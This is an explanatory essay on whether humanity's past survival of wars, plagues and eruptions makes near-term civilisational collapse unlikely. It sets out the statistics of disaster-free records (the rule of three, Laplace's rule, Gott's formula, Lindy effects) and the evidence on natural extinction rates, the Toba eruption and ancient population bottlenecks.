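# Does humanity's record of surviving crises show that civilisational collapse is unlikely soon?

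## What is the argument from past survival?

The argument from past survival holds that because humanity has come through every war, plague and famine so far, civilisation is unlikely to collapse in the coming decades, and people who warn that it might are exaggerating. Writers have used this argument against fears of national bankruptcy, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and, lately, artificial intelligence. Much of its appeal comes from its similarity to everyday reasoning. People trust a bridge that has carried traffic for a century, and they are usually right to. But "survived" can describe very different outcomes, and a good record implies a safe future only under assumptions that people who make the argument seldom state.

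### An old version and a new one

In 1829 Robert Southey, England's poet laureate, published a set of imaginary conversations with the ghost of Sir Thomas More, in which he argued that the country appeared to be rushing towards destruction. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay responded in *Southey's Colloquies on Society* (1830). He granted that nobody could strictly prove that people who said society had reached a turning point were wrong, but added, "But so said all who came before us ..."

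Macaulay's evidence was mostly about public debt. The patriots of 1640 thought that a million pounds a year would impoverish the country. Jonathan Swift despaired over a debt of £50 million, and the statesmen of 1783 despaired over £240 million. Macaulay reckoned that by 1830 the country could have paid off the debt of 1783 several times over if it had borrowed nothing since. He asked why people who see "nothing but improvement behind us" should expect "nothing but deterioration before us".

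People who quote that question on its own tend to leave out two features of the review. Macaulay was writing about the prosperity of one country, not the survival of the species or the collapse of world civilisation. He also made an exception. He knew of no people that had clearly gone backwards except through "violent and terrible calamities", and he named those that ruined the Roman empire and those that desolated Italy in the early sixteenth century. Nuclear war would be just such a calamity, so the review offers a good deal of comfort about taxes and bad government but very little about the dangers that now worry people most.

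The recent version of this argument comes from the political scientist John Mueller. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, responded to that figure the same month by listing earlier predictions of catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. H. G. Wells later said that the end of "everything we call life" was close at hand. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving towards a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. No such war came, and the Cold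 War ended with hardly a shot fired. Mueller concludes that the international system Morgenthau thought too unstable to last has proved quite stable.

Mueller's list does two jobs at once. That no third world war happened is evidence about how dangerous the world was. That Wells and Morgenthau got it wrong is evidence about how far to trust people who make forecasts of that kind. (The prime minister's case is awkward for both purposes, since the next war did come and killed tens of millions of people, though European civilisation outlived it.)

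Macaulay's theme recurs in Seavey's (2026) *End-of-History Illusion and the Age of Crisis*, which starts from the observation that every generation thinks it stands at history's turning point. That may be about right for fears of decline or of a religious end of the world, but it looks doubtful for fears of extinction. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, writes that for nearly all of Western history virtually everyone believed humanity to be indestructible. If so, few of the many mistaken prophets forecast what Hubinger fears, and "so said all who came before us" does not apply to it.

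### The steps of the argument

Set out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Humanity has survived every crisis so far.
2. Such a record shows that the risk in each year was low.
3. The risk ahead resembles the risk behind.
4. So collapse soon is unlikely, and warnings of it are overstated.

*Against doomism*, an undated OnlySky essay, gives the fullest list of past crises in support of the opening premise. The list runs from a population bottleneck around 70,000 years ago, which may have left as few as 2,000 people alive, through the Black Death and the 1918 influenza to the Cold War. The species has clearly survived, but the premise is a historical claim when applied to particular societies, and it may well be false. Testing it means asking whether past societies survived their crises and whether the survivors came out sturdier.

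Inferring a low yearly risk from a record without disaster is a statistical step. It depends on how much we can learn from a run of years without disaster about the risk in each year, and on what humanity's long existence rules out. It also depends on whether it matters that only survivors can look back, and on what nuclear close calls add to the evidence, because counting only outcomes treats a year of narrow escapes as a safe year.

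The premise that the future resembles the past assumes a constant risk, meaning that the yearly risk in the period ahead equals the yearly risk in the period observed. *Against doomism* defends this assumption with the "mediocrity principle", a working rule that there is nothing special about our vantage point. On that rule, it would be a strange coincidence if the people now alive witnessed the end. The essay then concedes that today's dangers may be bigger than any before, but replies that the ability to respond has grown too, with more scientists, more energy and closer ties of trade and diplomacy. That reply may be correct, but it no longer appeals to the record. It claims that the growth in danger and the growth in ability roughly cancel out, which a list of plagues survived without modern medicine cannot show. This raises the question of when a safe past stops being a guide. The risk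 might also have fallen, so a second question is whether a long quiet period shows that great wars and pandemics have become rarer.

The conclusion adds a judgement about the people who give warnings, though none of the three premises is about them. That judgement depends on a separate question, whether past false alarms discredit new warnings.

Some optimists do not rely on humanity's record of survival. Franzen, a technology journalist, thinks that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it did not, people would have comparably powerful AIs on their side. These claims are about how AIs would behave and what defenders could do, so they could be true or false regardless of how well humanity has survived past crises.

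### What "we survived" means

Extinction is the death of every human being. Civilisational collapse is a large, rapid and lasting loss of population, political order and economic complexity that some people survive. A collapse is global if it strikes most of the world, and regional otherwise. "Near-term" means within the next few decades, and at most a century.

If survival only means avoiding extinction, even the bottleneck of a couple of thousand people that *Against doomism* describes counts as a success. An essay in The Conversation argues similarly that *Homo sapiens*, having survived 250,000 years of ice ages, eruptions, pandemics and world wars, could easily last another 250,000. Its reasons are that people live on every continent, eat almost anything and adapt through culture faster than other animals adapt through genes. It adds that even if a pandemic or a nuclear war killed 99%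 of people, millions would remain to rebuild.

Applied to global collapse, the claim that humanity has survived every crisis so far means that most of the world has never lost its people, governments and economy at the same time. The 1918 influenza, for example, killed between 3% and 6% of everyone alive by common estimates, with deaths on every inhabited continent, yet states and trade carried on. This record is much shorter than the record of the species' survival, because a civilisation linked closely enough to collapse as a whole has existed for a few centuries at most. The survival of hunter-gatherers through an ice age is not evidence that such a civilisation is robust.

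The claim that "we" have always survived is untrue for regional collapses. The western Roman empire lost its central government and much of its infrastructure, as Macaulay conceded when he listed his exceptions. "We" survived that only in the sense that people elsewhere, and the descendants of some Romans, went on living.

Survival of the species is easily confused with survival of civilisation. *Against doomism* acknowledges that countries and political orders have collapsed, adds that "as a species, we endured", and then predicts that the world will get a little more prosperous. But the species could also endure a global collapse, so its past endurance is weak evidence for continued prosperity. The essay in The Conversation distinguishes the two kinds of survival. It predicts that the species will last, but allows for a breakdown in which most people die and the rest scavenge or go back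 to subsistence farming. "Survival sets a pretty low bar," it notes. Even if wholly convincing, that essay gives readers a reason to worry less about extinction but hardly any reason to worry less about collapse.

### A driver with no accidents

The example of a driver who has gone ten years without an accident can illustrate three terms that help describe how much evidence a clean record provides.

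The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For this driver, it is the chance of a first accident in year eleven. Nobody can observe this rate directly, so people have to estimate it from the driver's own history or the records of other drivers.

The base rate is how often an event has happened among comparable cases in the past. An insurer gets it by counting accidents among drivers of similar age in similar places. The set of cases chosen as comparable is called the reference class, and the insurer will get a different figure from all licence-holders than from teenagers with fast cars. Insurers can count millions of drivers, but there has been only one worldwide industrial civilisation, and it has not collapsed. Anyone who wants a base rate for its collapse must either take one from smaller and older societies or do without.

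The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose the driver is either careful, with a 1-in-100 chance of an accident each year, or reckless, with a 1-in-10 chance. About 90 out of 100 careful drivers will get through ten years without an accident, compared with about 35 out of 100 reckless drivers. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.6 in favour of "careful". This is evidence that the driver is careful, but it is weaker than most people would guess, because many reckless drivers also go ten years without an accident.

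### Three conclusions of different strength

People who appeal to past survival may be making any of three claims: that it is some evidence of safety, that it makes near-term collapse unlikely, or that it discredits people who warn of collapse. The first claim is the weakest, and it can be true even if the other two are false.

Imagine that our driver works for a delivery firm where 90 of every 100 drivers are reckless. After ten years, about 31 of those 90 still have a clean record, along with about 9 of the 10 careful drivers. A driver with a clean record therefore has a better than one-in-five chance of being careful, up from one in ten. The record is evidence of safety, but the driver is still probably reckless, and an accident in the next few years is a serious possibility. To conclude that an accident is improbable, the manager needs information about the firm that no single driver's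 record contains. The manager also needs driving conditions to stay the same, because ten clean years in a van are little evidence of how safe the driver will be in a first winter on a motorcycle.

A stronger claim is that past warnings of disaster have failed, so new ones deserve little trust. Thomas (2026), in *Will AI cause Doomsday?*, comes close to making it. After describing several failed predictions of doomsday, including ones involving Halley's Comet and a hen in Leeds whose eggs bore a message about the Second Coming, he writes that history gives little reason to believe the latest one. Yet he also recommends caution about AI and thinks nuclear weapons are the greater threat, so he does not dismiss every warning.

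Even if near-term collapse really is improbable, past survival is only weak evidence against forecasts that give disaster a low probability. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within the decade already thinks it improbable, and ten more years of survival would do little to separate that forecast from one of zero. Mueller mocks such forecasters for hedging, saying that if everyone is still here in ten years, the alarmists will be free to announce that they were 90% right. But a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% can't honestly say anything else. Morgenthau, by contrast, said that nothing could prevent the war, so every year without it has counted heavily against his forecast.

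## How much can a run of years without disaster say about the yearly risk?

Suppose that a danger became possible 81 years ago and has never struck. Nuclear war is the obvious example, since the atomic bomb dates from 1945, but for now we will leave the danger unnamed and assume that there have been no narrow escapes either. With no base rate to draw on, the years without disaster are the only evidence that the yearly risk is low.

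### The chance of a clean record

If a disaster happens with probability r in any given year, the chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − r. The chance of getting through two years is (1 − r) × (1 − r), and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. This assumes that r stays the same and that a quiet year does not change the odds for the next one.

The formula normally takes a known risk and gives the chance of survival. Statisticians also use it as a likelihood, calculating how probable a record of 81 years without disaster would be for each candidate value of r. The last column below gives the chance of at least one disaster in the next 50 years if r stays the same.

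| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of disaster in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002 | over 99% |
| 3.7% | 0.05 | 85% |
| 1% | 0.44 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.5% |

If the yearly risk were 10%, the chance of going 81 years without disaster would be about two in ten thousand. Such a run is more than 2,000 times as likely if the yearly risk is 1%, so anyone who started out believing in 10% needs overwhelming independent reasons to keep believing it.

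The evidence weakens quickly lower down the table. The record favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one, which is slightly weaker than the evidence that ten clean years gave for the driver being careful. It favours 0.01% over 0.1% by a ratio of just 1.08, which is practically no evidence. Quiet years can largely rule out risks so high that a disaster would probably have happened by now, but they barely help to distinguish between lower risks.

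At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of disaster within 50 years is 39%, while at 0.1% it is 5%. The view that collapse is unlikely soon therefore requires a yearly risk of something like 0.1%, and 81 quiet years provide little evidence for that. The record would favour 0.1% over 1% by twenty to one only after about 330 quiet years, including the 81 so far.

### The rule of three

Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has a perfect safety record. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains a shortcut from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If none of n patients has had a complication, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n.

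The rule comes from finding the highest yearly risk, r, at which n years without disaster would still be plausible, taking a probability of 5% as the cutoff. This means solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. The exact solution, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for small trials, is r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is close to 3/n when n is large. For 81 years without disaster, 3/n gives 3.7% a year and the exact formula gives 3.6%.

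Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on how many patients each team had treated. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature or even irresponsible to declare keyhole surgery the method of choice based on one such series.

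A steady risk of 3.7% a year would mean an 85% chance of disaster within 50 years, so the bound alone is no reason to feel reassured about the coming decades. It is also no reason to believe that the risk is anywhere near 3.7%, because a yearly risk of zero would have produced the same record. "95% confident" means that if the risk were higher than 3.7%, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the risk is below 3.7%.

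*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism of using the bound as an estimate compounds when people combine several dangers. If ten separate dangers have each had the same 81 quiet years, adding up their bounds suggests that the total risk could be as high as 37% a year. But the ten together have also had 81 quiet years, so the rule of three puts the bound on their total risk at 3.7%.

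### From a bound to a forecast

Forecasting requires a probability that the danger will strike, not just an upper bound on it. The oldest method for estimating one is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. He imagined drawing balls from an urn of black and white balls in an unknown proportion and replacing each ball after drawing it. If every proportion is equally likely at the start, then after n white balls in a row the chance that the next one is black is 1/(n + 2). If each draw represents a year and a black ball represents a disaster, 81 years without disaster give a probability of 1/83, or 1.2%, for the coming year.

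Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He assumed that history went back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. Many later writers ridiculed him for it. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that they usually quote the figure without his next sentence, which says that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Laplace meant the calculation for someone who knows only how many times the sun has risen. People who worry about a particular danger, or who dismiss it, generally know much more than how many years have passed without it.

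The rule is also flawed when applied to time, because its answer depends on how the time is divided into draws. Unlike balls drawn one at a time, a century has no natural division. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists, Ada and Byron, who apply the rule to a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. Ada counts the decade as one trial and gets a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Byron counts it as ten one-year trials and gets 10/21, or 48%.

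The estimate from the 81 quiet years also depends on how the record is divided. The chance of disaster in the next 81 years is 33% if the record counts as one trial, 43% if it counts as three trials of 27 years, and almost 50% if it counts as 81 trials of one year.

The seismologists disagree because they began with different priors, meaning different spreads of belief over the possible risks before seeing any evidence. Treating every probability of disaster *per trial* as equally likely is a much more pessimistic assumption when the trials are short. Ada's prior gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while Byron's yearly prior gives it 1/11. Someone who had adopted the yearly prior 81 years ago would have given civilisation a 1-in-82 chance of getting this far without the disaster.

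One way round this is to cut the record into finer and finer pieces and see where the answer settles. After n quiet years, the probability that the danger strikes within the next m years settles at

m / (m + n).

Sevilla and Erdil call this the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, because it gives the same answer whether time is measured in days, years or centuries. For our danger, it gives a probability of 10/91 (11%) for the next ten years, 50/131 (38%) for the next 50 and 55% for the next 100.

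These figures are alarming for a record with no disasters, and they depend on Sevilla and Erdil's decision to add one imaginary event to the count. They wanted to use a prior that favours no particular timescale, but with no events on record, that prior leads to the absurd conclusion that disaster will certainly never come. Adding the event makes low risks artificially unlikely, and they warn that the rule is a poor guide where there are good reasons to expect a long wait. They also advise against using it to forecast much further ahead than the record reaches back.

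### Gott and the Berlin Wall

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the same formula by a route that looks completely different. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he was on holiday in Berlin in 1969 and wondered how long the Wall, then eight years old, would last. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but the timing of his visit wasn't special either, so he reckoned there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If it did, the Wall's remaining life would be between a third of its current age and three times that age, or between two and two-thirds and 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later.

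More generally, if the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's life, the probability that it falls within the first fraction X of that life is X. A thing that is n years old will last at least m more years only if the present falls within the first n/(n + m) of its life, so the probability that it lasts that long is n/(n + m). An 81-year quiet spell therefore has a 62% chance of lasting at least another 50 years and a 38% chance of ending sooner, as in the time-invariant rule.

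Gott usually states his predictions as a 95% range, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) reports that he tested this on the 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993, and about 94.5% of them left office within the range. This is a good result for a formula whose only input is a length of time, but the range is very wide. For the 81 quiet years, it runs from about two years to more than three thousand.

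In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves thinks that Gott's reasoning fails once the age is known. For a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday, Gott's formula gives an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. These chances are obviously too high, given how long people live. On Caves's analysis, learning a thing's age rules out lifespans shorter than that age but doesn't change the relative probabilities a person assigns to the rest, and assuming that one is observing at a random moment adds nothing.

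In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old, and for each of these he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. Caves (2008) reports that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet. Gott replies that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that the formula works for a dog picked at random. He is right about randomly picked dogs, because about half the dogs in a mixed group are in the first half of their lives. But anyone estimating how long a particular twelve-year-old dog will live should use what is known about dogs.

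Gott has a better case with disasters that have never happened, because there is no equivalent of a table of dogs' lifespans for them. Caves accepts that the formula is the best choice when nobody can identify any relevant timescale. He also shows that it requires a prior in which the probability of a total lifespan of T years is proportional to 1/T². Sevilla and Erdil's imaginary event amounts to treating every yearly rate of disaster as equally likely, which gives exactly that prior. Laplace's rule and Gott's formula both give 38%, but their agreement shouldn't increase anyone's confidence in the figure, since both rest on the same assumption.

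### How much depends on the prior

Treating every yearly risk from 0 to 10% as equally likely is less neutral than it sounds, because it means being 90% sure, before seeing any evidence, that the risk is above 1% a year. Another seemingly neutral choice is to treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, so that a risk between 0.001% and 0.01% is as probable as one between 1% and 10%. The table shows how the 81 quiet years change each of these priors and three simpler ones.

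| Belief before the record | Chance of disaster within 50 years, before the record | The same, after 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Every yearly risk from 0 to 10% equally likely | 80% | 38% |
| Nine to one in favour of 1% over 0.1% | 36% | 33% |
| 1% and 0.1% equally likely | 22% | 16% |
| Every order of magnitude from 0.001% to 10% equally likely | 24% | 7% |
| Nine to one in favour of 0.1% over 1% | 8% | 7% |

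In every row the record lowers the estimate, so the optimists are right that it counts as evidence of safety. The drop is large only for people who took risks of several per cent a year seriously. Someone who began at nine to one in favour of a 1% yearly risk lowers their estimate from 36% to 33%, while someone who began at nine to one against it goes from 8% to 7%. Both have updated correctly on the same 81 years, yet their estimates still differ by a factor of about five.

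Statisticians have known for some time that risk estimates are unusually sensitive to the prior when the record contains no events. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) compared three priors that textbooks recommend for people who want to assume as little as possible, and found that they give very different results when the count is zero (*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*). After 81 quiet years, they put the risk for next year at 1.2%, 0.6% and zero.

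The estimate depends less on the choice of prior once there are events to count. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile will have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or above between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. When they use only the latest three such earthquakes, a prior that favours no timescale gives 38% and Laplace's rule gives 24%. With fourteen earthquakes, going back to 1906, the two methods give 44% and 40%.

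Winkler and colleagues' remedy is to put real knowledge into the prior. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, doctors have given a new X-ray contrast agent to 167 patients and none has had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the risk of such a reaction at 1.8%. But the old agent caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and we can reasonably expect the new one to be roughly similar. A prior built on that expectation lowers the 95% bound by a factor of about sixteen, to 0.11%, and gives a best estimate of 0.022%.

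A danger that could bring down civilisation has no earlier version whose rate we know, so the prior has to be based on something else, such as how the danger works, what would have to go wrong for it to strike, or how often smaller disasters of the same kind have happened. People may have good arguments about those things. But if they conclude that the probability of near-term disaster is 7% rather than 33%, the lower figure comes mostly from those arguments and very little from the 81 years without disaster.

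### Why the estimate falls when nothing has improved

The time-invariant rule puts the risk for the coming year at 1/(n + 1), which gets smaller with every quiet year. This decline doesn't imply that civilisation is getting sturdier, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect*.

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to go on lasting. A book that has been in print for three hundred years, for example, will probably outlast one in print for three. The writer Nassim Taleb, who popularised the idea, took a long life as a sign that a thing is "aging in reverse", becoming more robust as it gets older. Some things may well do that, but Ord shows that the effect also appears when the hazard rate never changes, provided that nobody knows what it is.

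Suppose 1,000 worlds face the same danger we do. The risk is a constant 1% a year in 500 of them and a constant 0.1% in the other 500. Someone who doesn't know which kind of world they live in should initially put the risk at 0.55% a year. After 81 years, the disaster has struck about 278 of the riskier worlds and 39 of the safer ones. Among the worlds still untouched, safer ones now outnumber riskier ones by about two to one, so their inhabitants should lower the estimate to 0.39%. The estimate falls because they have learned something about which kind of world they probably live in, although the risk in each world is unchanged.

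Ord considers a case where the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and every value from zero to some maximum is equally likely at first. As the number of quiet years, t, grows, the estimated yearly risk approaches 1/t. If the maximum is 10% a year, the estimate starts at 5% and falls to 4.2% after ten quiet years, 1.2% after 81 and 0.6% after 162. The quiet years lower the estimate without lowering the risk itself, since "the change is in the observer, not in the object being observed".

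More surprisingly, the estimate can fall even when the danger is known to be growing. Suppose the hazard rate rises in direct proportion to time, but nobody knows how steeply. With the same kind of even spread over the possible slopes, the estimate after t quiet years is about 2/t, which still falls every year. Each quiet year is evidence that the slope is gentle, and this outweighs the known upward trend. Ord finds the same result when the hazard rises as any fixed power of time. The effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age.

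The effect also fades if the risk cannot be arbitrarily close to zero. In the 1,000 worlds, the estimate would fall to 0.11% a year after 500 quiet years and could hardly fall further, because no world has a risk below 0.1%. When the hazard rate is already known, the effect does not occur at all. Caves gives the example of an excited atom that decays after 20 minutes on average. If it has survived for 15 minutes, Gott's formula gives it a 20% chance of lasting at least another hour, but the real chance is 5%, the same as for an atom excited a moment ago. Survival also adds little information when there are good statistics on similar things. After looking at a life table drawn from millions of people, nobody learns much about human mortality from one more person still being alive.

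### An average over the whole period

Nearly all the calculations so far have assumed that the risk stays constant from year to year. If it varies, the probability of surviving the whole period is e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazard rates over that period and e is about 2.718. The order of the high-risk and low-risk years doesn't affect the result.

Suppose the yearly risks over the 81 years added up to 0.4, which gives a 67% chance of surviving the whole period. The risk could have been zero in the first year and 0.5% a year for the next 80, zero for 71 years and then 4% a year for ten, or 4% a year for the first ten years and zero since. The record is equally probable under all three, so the likelihood ratio between any two is exactly one, and the record doesn't help us choose between them.

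The three cases give very different forecasts. If the latest rate continues, the chance of disaster in the next decade is about 5% in the steady case, 33% if all the danger came in the last ten years, and zero if it all came in the first ten. Over the next 50 years, the figures are 22%, 86% and zero. Choosing the steady case requires assuming that the risk is constant, and the evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the record.

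The storage company Backblaze publishes a failure rate for its hard drives, calculated by dividing the number of failures by the number of drive-years. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) notes that this figure, too, estimates only an average hazard over the drives and ages in the count. But because many drives fail at different ages, engineers can also trace how the hazard changes with age, and so tell faulty new drives from drives that are wearing out. This method can't show how the risk to civilisation changes over time, because there is only a single civilisation to study and it has not failed.

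The rule of three has the same limitation. It bounds only the total hazard over the whole period, which a clean record keeps below about 3, because a total of 3 would leave a chance of only e^(−3), or about 0.05, of seeing no disaster. Spread evenly over 81 years, that limit is 3.7% a year. But the record is equally compatible with all of the hazard falling in the last ten years, in which case the exact formula allows a risk as high as 26% a year. Anyone who applies the 3.7% figure to the present needs evidence from outside the record that the danger in the earlier 71 years was much like the danger in the last ten.

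## What does humanity's long existence rule out?

Eighty-one quiet years are barely enough to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, but *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,500 times as long. People who point to the ice ages and eruptions that humanity survived are appealing to this longer record, which is excellent evidence that the risk from some dangers is low. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to work out how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be.

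The time humanity has already survived reflects the combined risk from all natural dangers, including unknown ones. Adding up the chances of asteroid strikes, eruptions and other known hazards would leave out the unknown dangers, and those chances are themselves very uncertain.

### The bounds

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant yearly extinction rate, μ. The chance that a species lasts at least t years is then

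e^(−μt),

which is almost exactly what (1 − r)ⁿ gives when the risk is small. Fossils lend the assumption some support, since the risk of extinction seems to stay roughly constant over time in many groups of animals. If the rate did vary, the same calculation would still bound its average.

The oldest fossils securely identified as modern human, from Ethiopia, are about 200,000 years old. If the extinction rate had been 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have been one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use both rates as upper bounds, and get stricter bounds by counting from an earlier date.

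| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk with relative likelihood of one in ten | Yearly risk with relative likelihood of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

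Even the weakest of these bounds, 1 in 14,000 a year, amounts to only 0.7% a century, and the strictest to about 0.01%.

"Relative likelihood" here is a likelihood ratio. It compares each candidate rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, which is so low that surviving 200,000 years would be almost certain.

The probability that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000 depends on the prior, so a relative likelihood of one in ten does not by itself make it 10%. It is 10% if every rate between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 is equally likely at the start, but about 0.6% if every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely. The bound set at a relative likelihood of one in a million is much less sensitive to the prior. Someone who began with odds of a thousand to one in favour of a rate of 1 in 14,000 over the baseline rate would end up with odds of a thousand to one against it.

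The bottom row of the table is less secure than the others. Several human species lived during those two million years, and the genus would have survived as long as any one of them did. All but one have since died out. The figure of 1 in 870,000 is therefore a bound on the chance of losing the whole genus, which for much of that time was less likely to die out than a single species.

### Other species and older disasters

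Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bounds against four other kinds of evidence, partly to guard against the bias that arises because only survivors can examine their own past. Extinctions of other mammals millions of years ago are less subject to this bias, because they had little bearing on whether scientists would exist today.

The highest fossil-based estimate they give for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for a typical species. Most other estimates are several times lower. All of them are well within the bounds based on 200,000 years of human survival. The highest estimate exceeds the strictest bound of 1 in 870,000, however, so the two are consistent only if humans are hardier than the average mammal, which they may well be given their large numbers, wide range and varied diet.

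Hominins, humans and their extinct relatives, are a closer comparison. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species spans about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. If the risk of extinction is constant over time, those medians correspond to yearly risks of roughly 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million.

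Most disasters that could plausibly kill everyone are rarer still. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once every 6 million years. Flood basalts, huge eruptions of lava that geologists link to mass extinctions, happen every 20 to 30 million years. There have been five major mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or 18 on a broader count, which is about one every 30 million years.

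An older estimate put volcanic eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material at one every 1.1 million years, but a newer one puts them at one every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the newer rate exceeds their weakest bound, 1 in 14,000 per year. It is actually slightly below that bound, though far above their bound of 1 in 87,000. If the newer estimate is right, humanity has lived through about a dozen such eruptions, so either they seldom threaten extinction or our ancestors were extremely lucky.

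### How close did extinction come?

The formula gives the same result whether humanity escaped narrowly or easily, so it matters whether humanity nearly died out. The eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago was probably the largest that people have witnessed. Some researchers have argued that it caused a "volcanic winter" and reduced humanity to a few thousand people, much like the bottleneck that *Against doomism* lists among past crises.

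Snyder-Beattie and colleagues already had reasons for doubt, because people at sites in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption and most great apes show no population crash at the time. But some of the climate records averaged conditions over decades, so they could have missed a short, severe catastrophe.

Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, filled that gap using mud from Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. Each year a dark layer forms in the wetter months and a pale layer forms in the main dry season, when cooling and wind stir up nutrients that feed microscopic algae. A thick pale layer lies just above the Toba ash, after some 260 years with hardly any pale layers, and a faint dark layer follows it. They take these as signs of a cool dry season and then poor rains. The disturbance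 lasted less than two years, and they estimate that the cooling was about 0.5°C at most. Equally thick pale layers formed in later decades without any eruption to explain them. Park and colleagues conclude that Toba probably had little effect on people in Africa.

Elsewhere the evidence is more mixed. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020) found that people lived in northern India both before and after the eruption (*Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*). *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (2026) describes a gap in settlement in south-east Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after, and suggests Toba as a possible cause. But even if the eruption did wipe out the people of Arabia, people in other regions survived.

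Genetic evidence also counts against a worldwide population crash. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* (2014) estimates that between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago, the effective population size (roughly the number of people who bred) fell to 74% of its earlier peak among the ancestors of the Khoisan of southern Africa, 31% among those of the Yoruba of West Africa, and 8% or 9% among those of Asians and Europeans. A global catastrophe should have hit all of them hard. The unequal declines look more like the result of small groups leaving Africa and founding new populations.

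In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that humanity's ancestors had dwindled to about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The figure counts only those who passed on their genes, not everyone alive, as the Natural History Museum explains in *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*. Hu and colleagues still thought the bottleneck had brought our ancestors close to extinction.

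Their method, FitCoal, starts from a count of rare, common and intermediate genetic variants, then looks for the population history that best predicts that tally. But very different histories can predict nearly the same tally. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, used another program, mushi, to construct a history with only a mild decline that matched the tally almost as well. When they gave FitCoal the tally from that history, it inferred a severe bottleneck, though the history contained none. Two other methods, run on data simulated from the same history, recovered roughly the right answer.

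Deng and colleagues also thought it suspicious that Hu and colleagues found the bottleneck in African populations but not in others. African and non-African populations shared ancestors until less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should be detectable in both. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it. Scepticism had been widespread from the start. One geneticist told the news agency AFP that specialists were "pretty much unanimous" in finding the claim unconvincing (Lawler, 2023).

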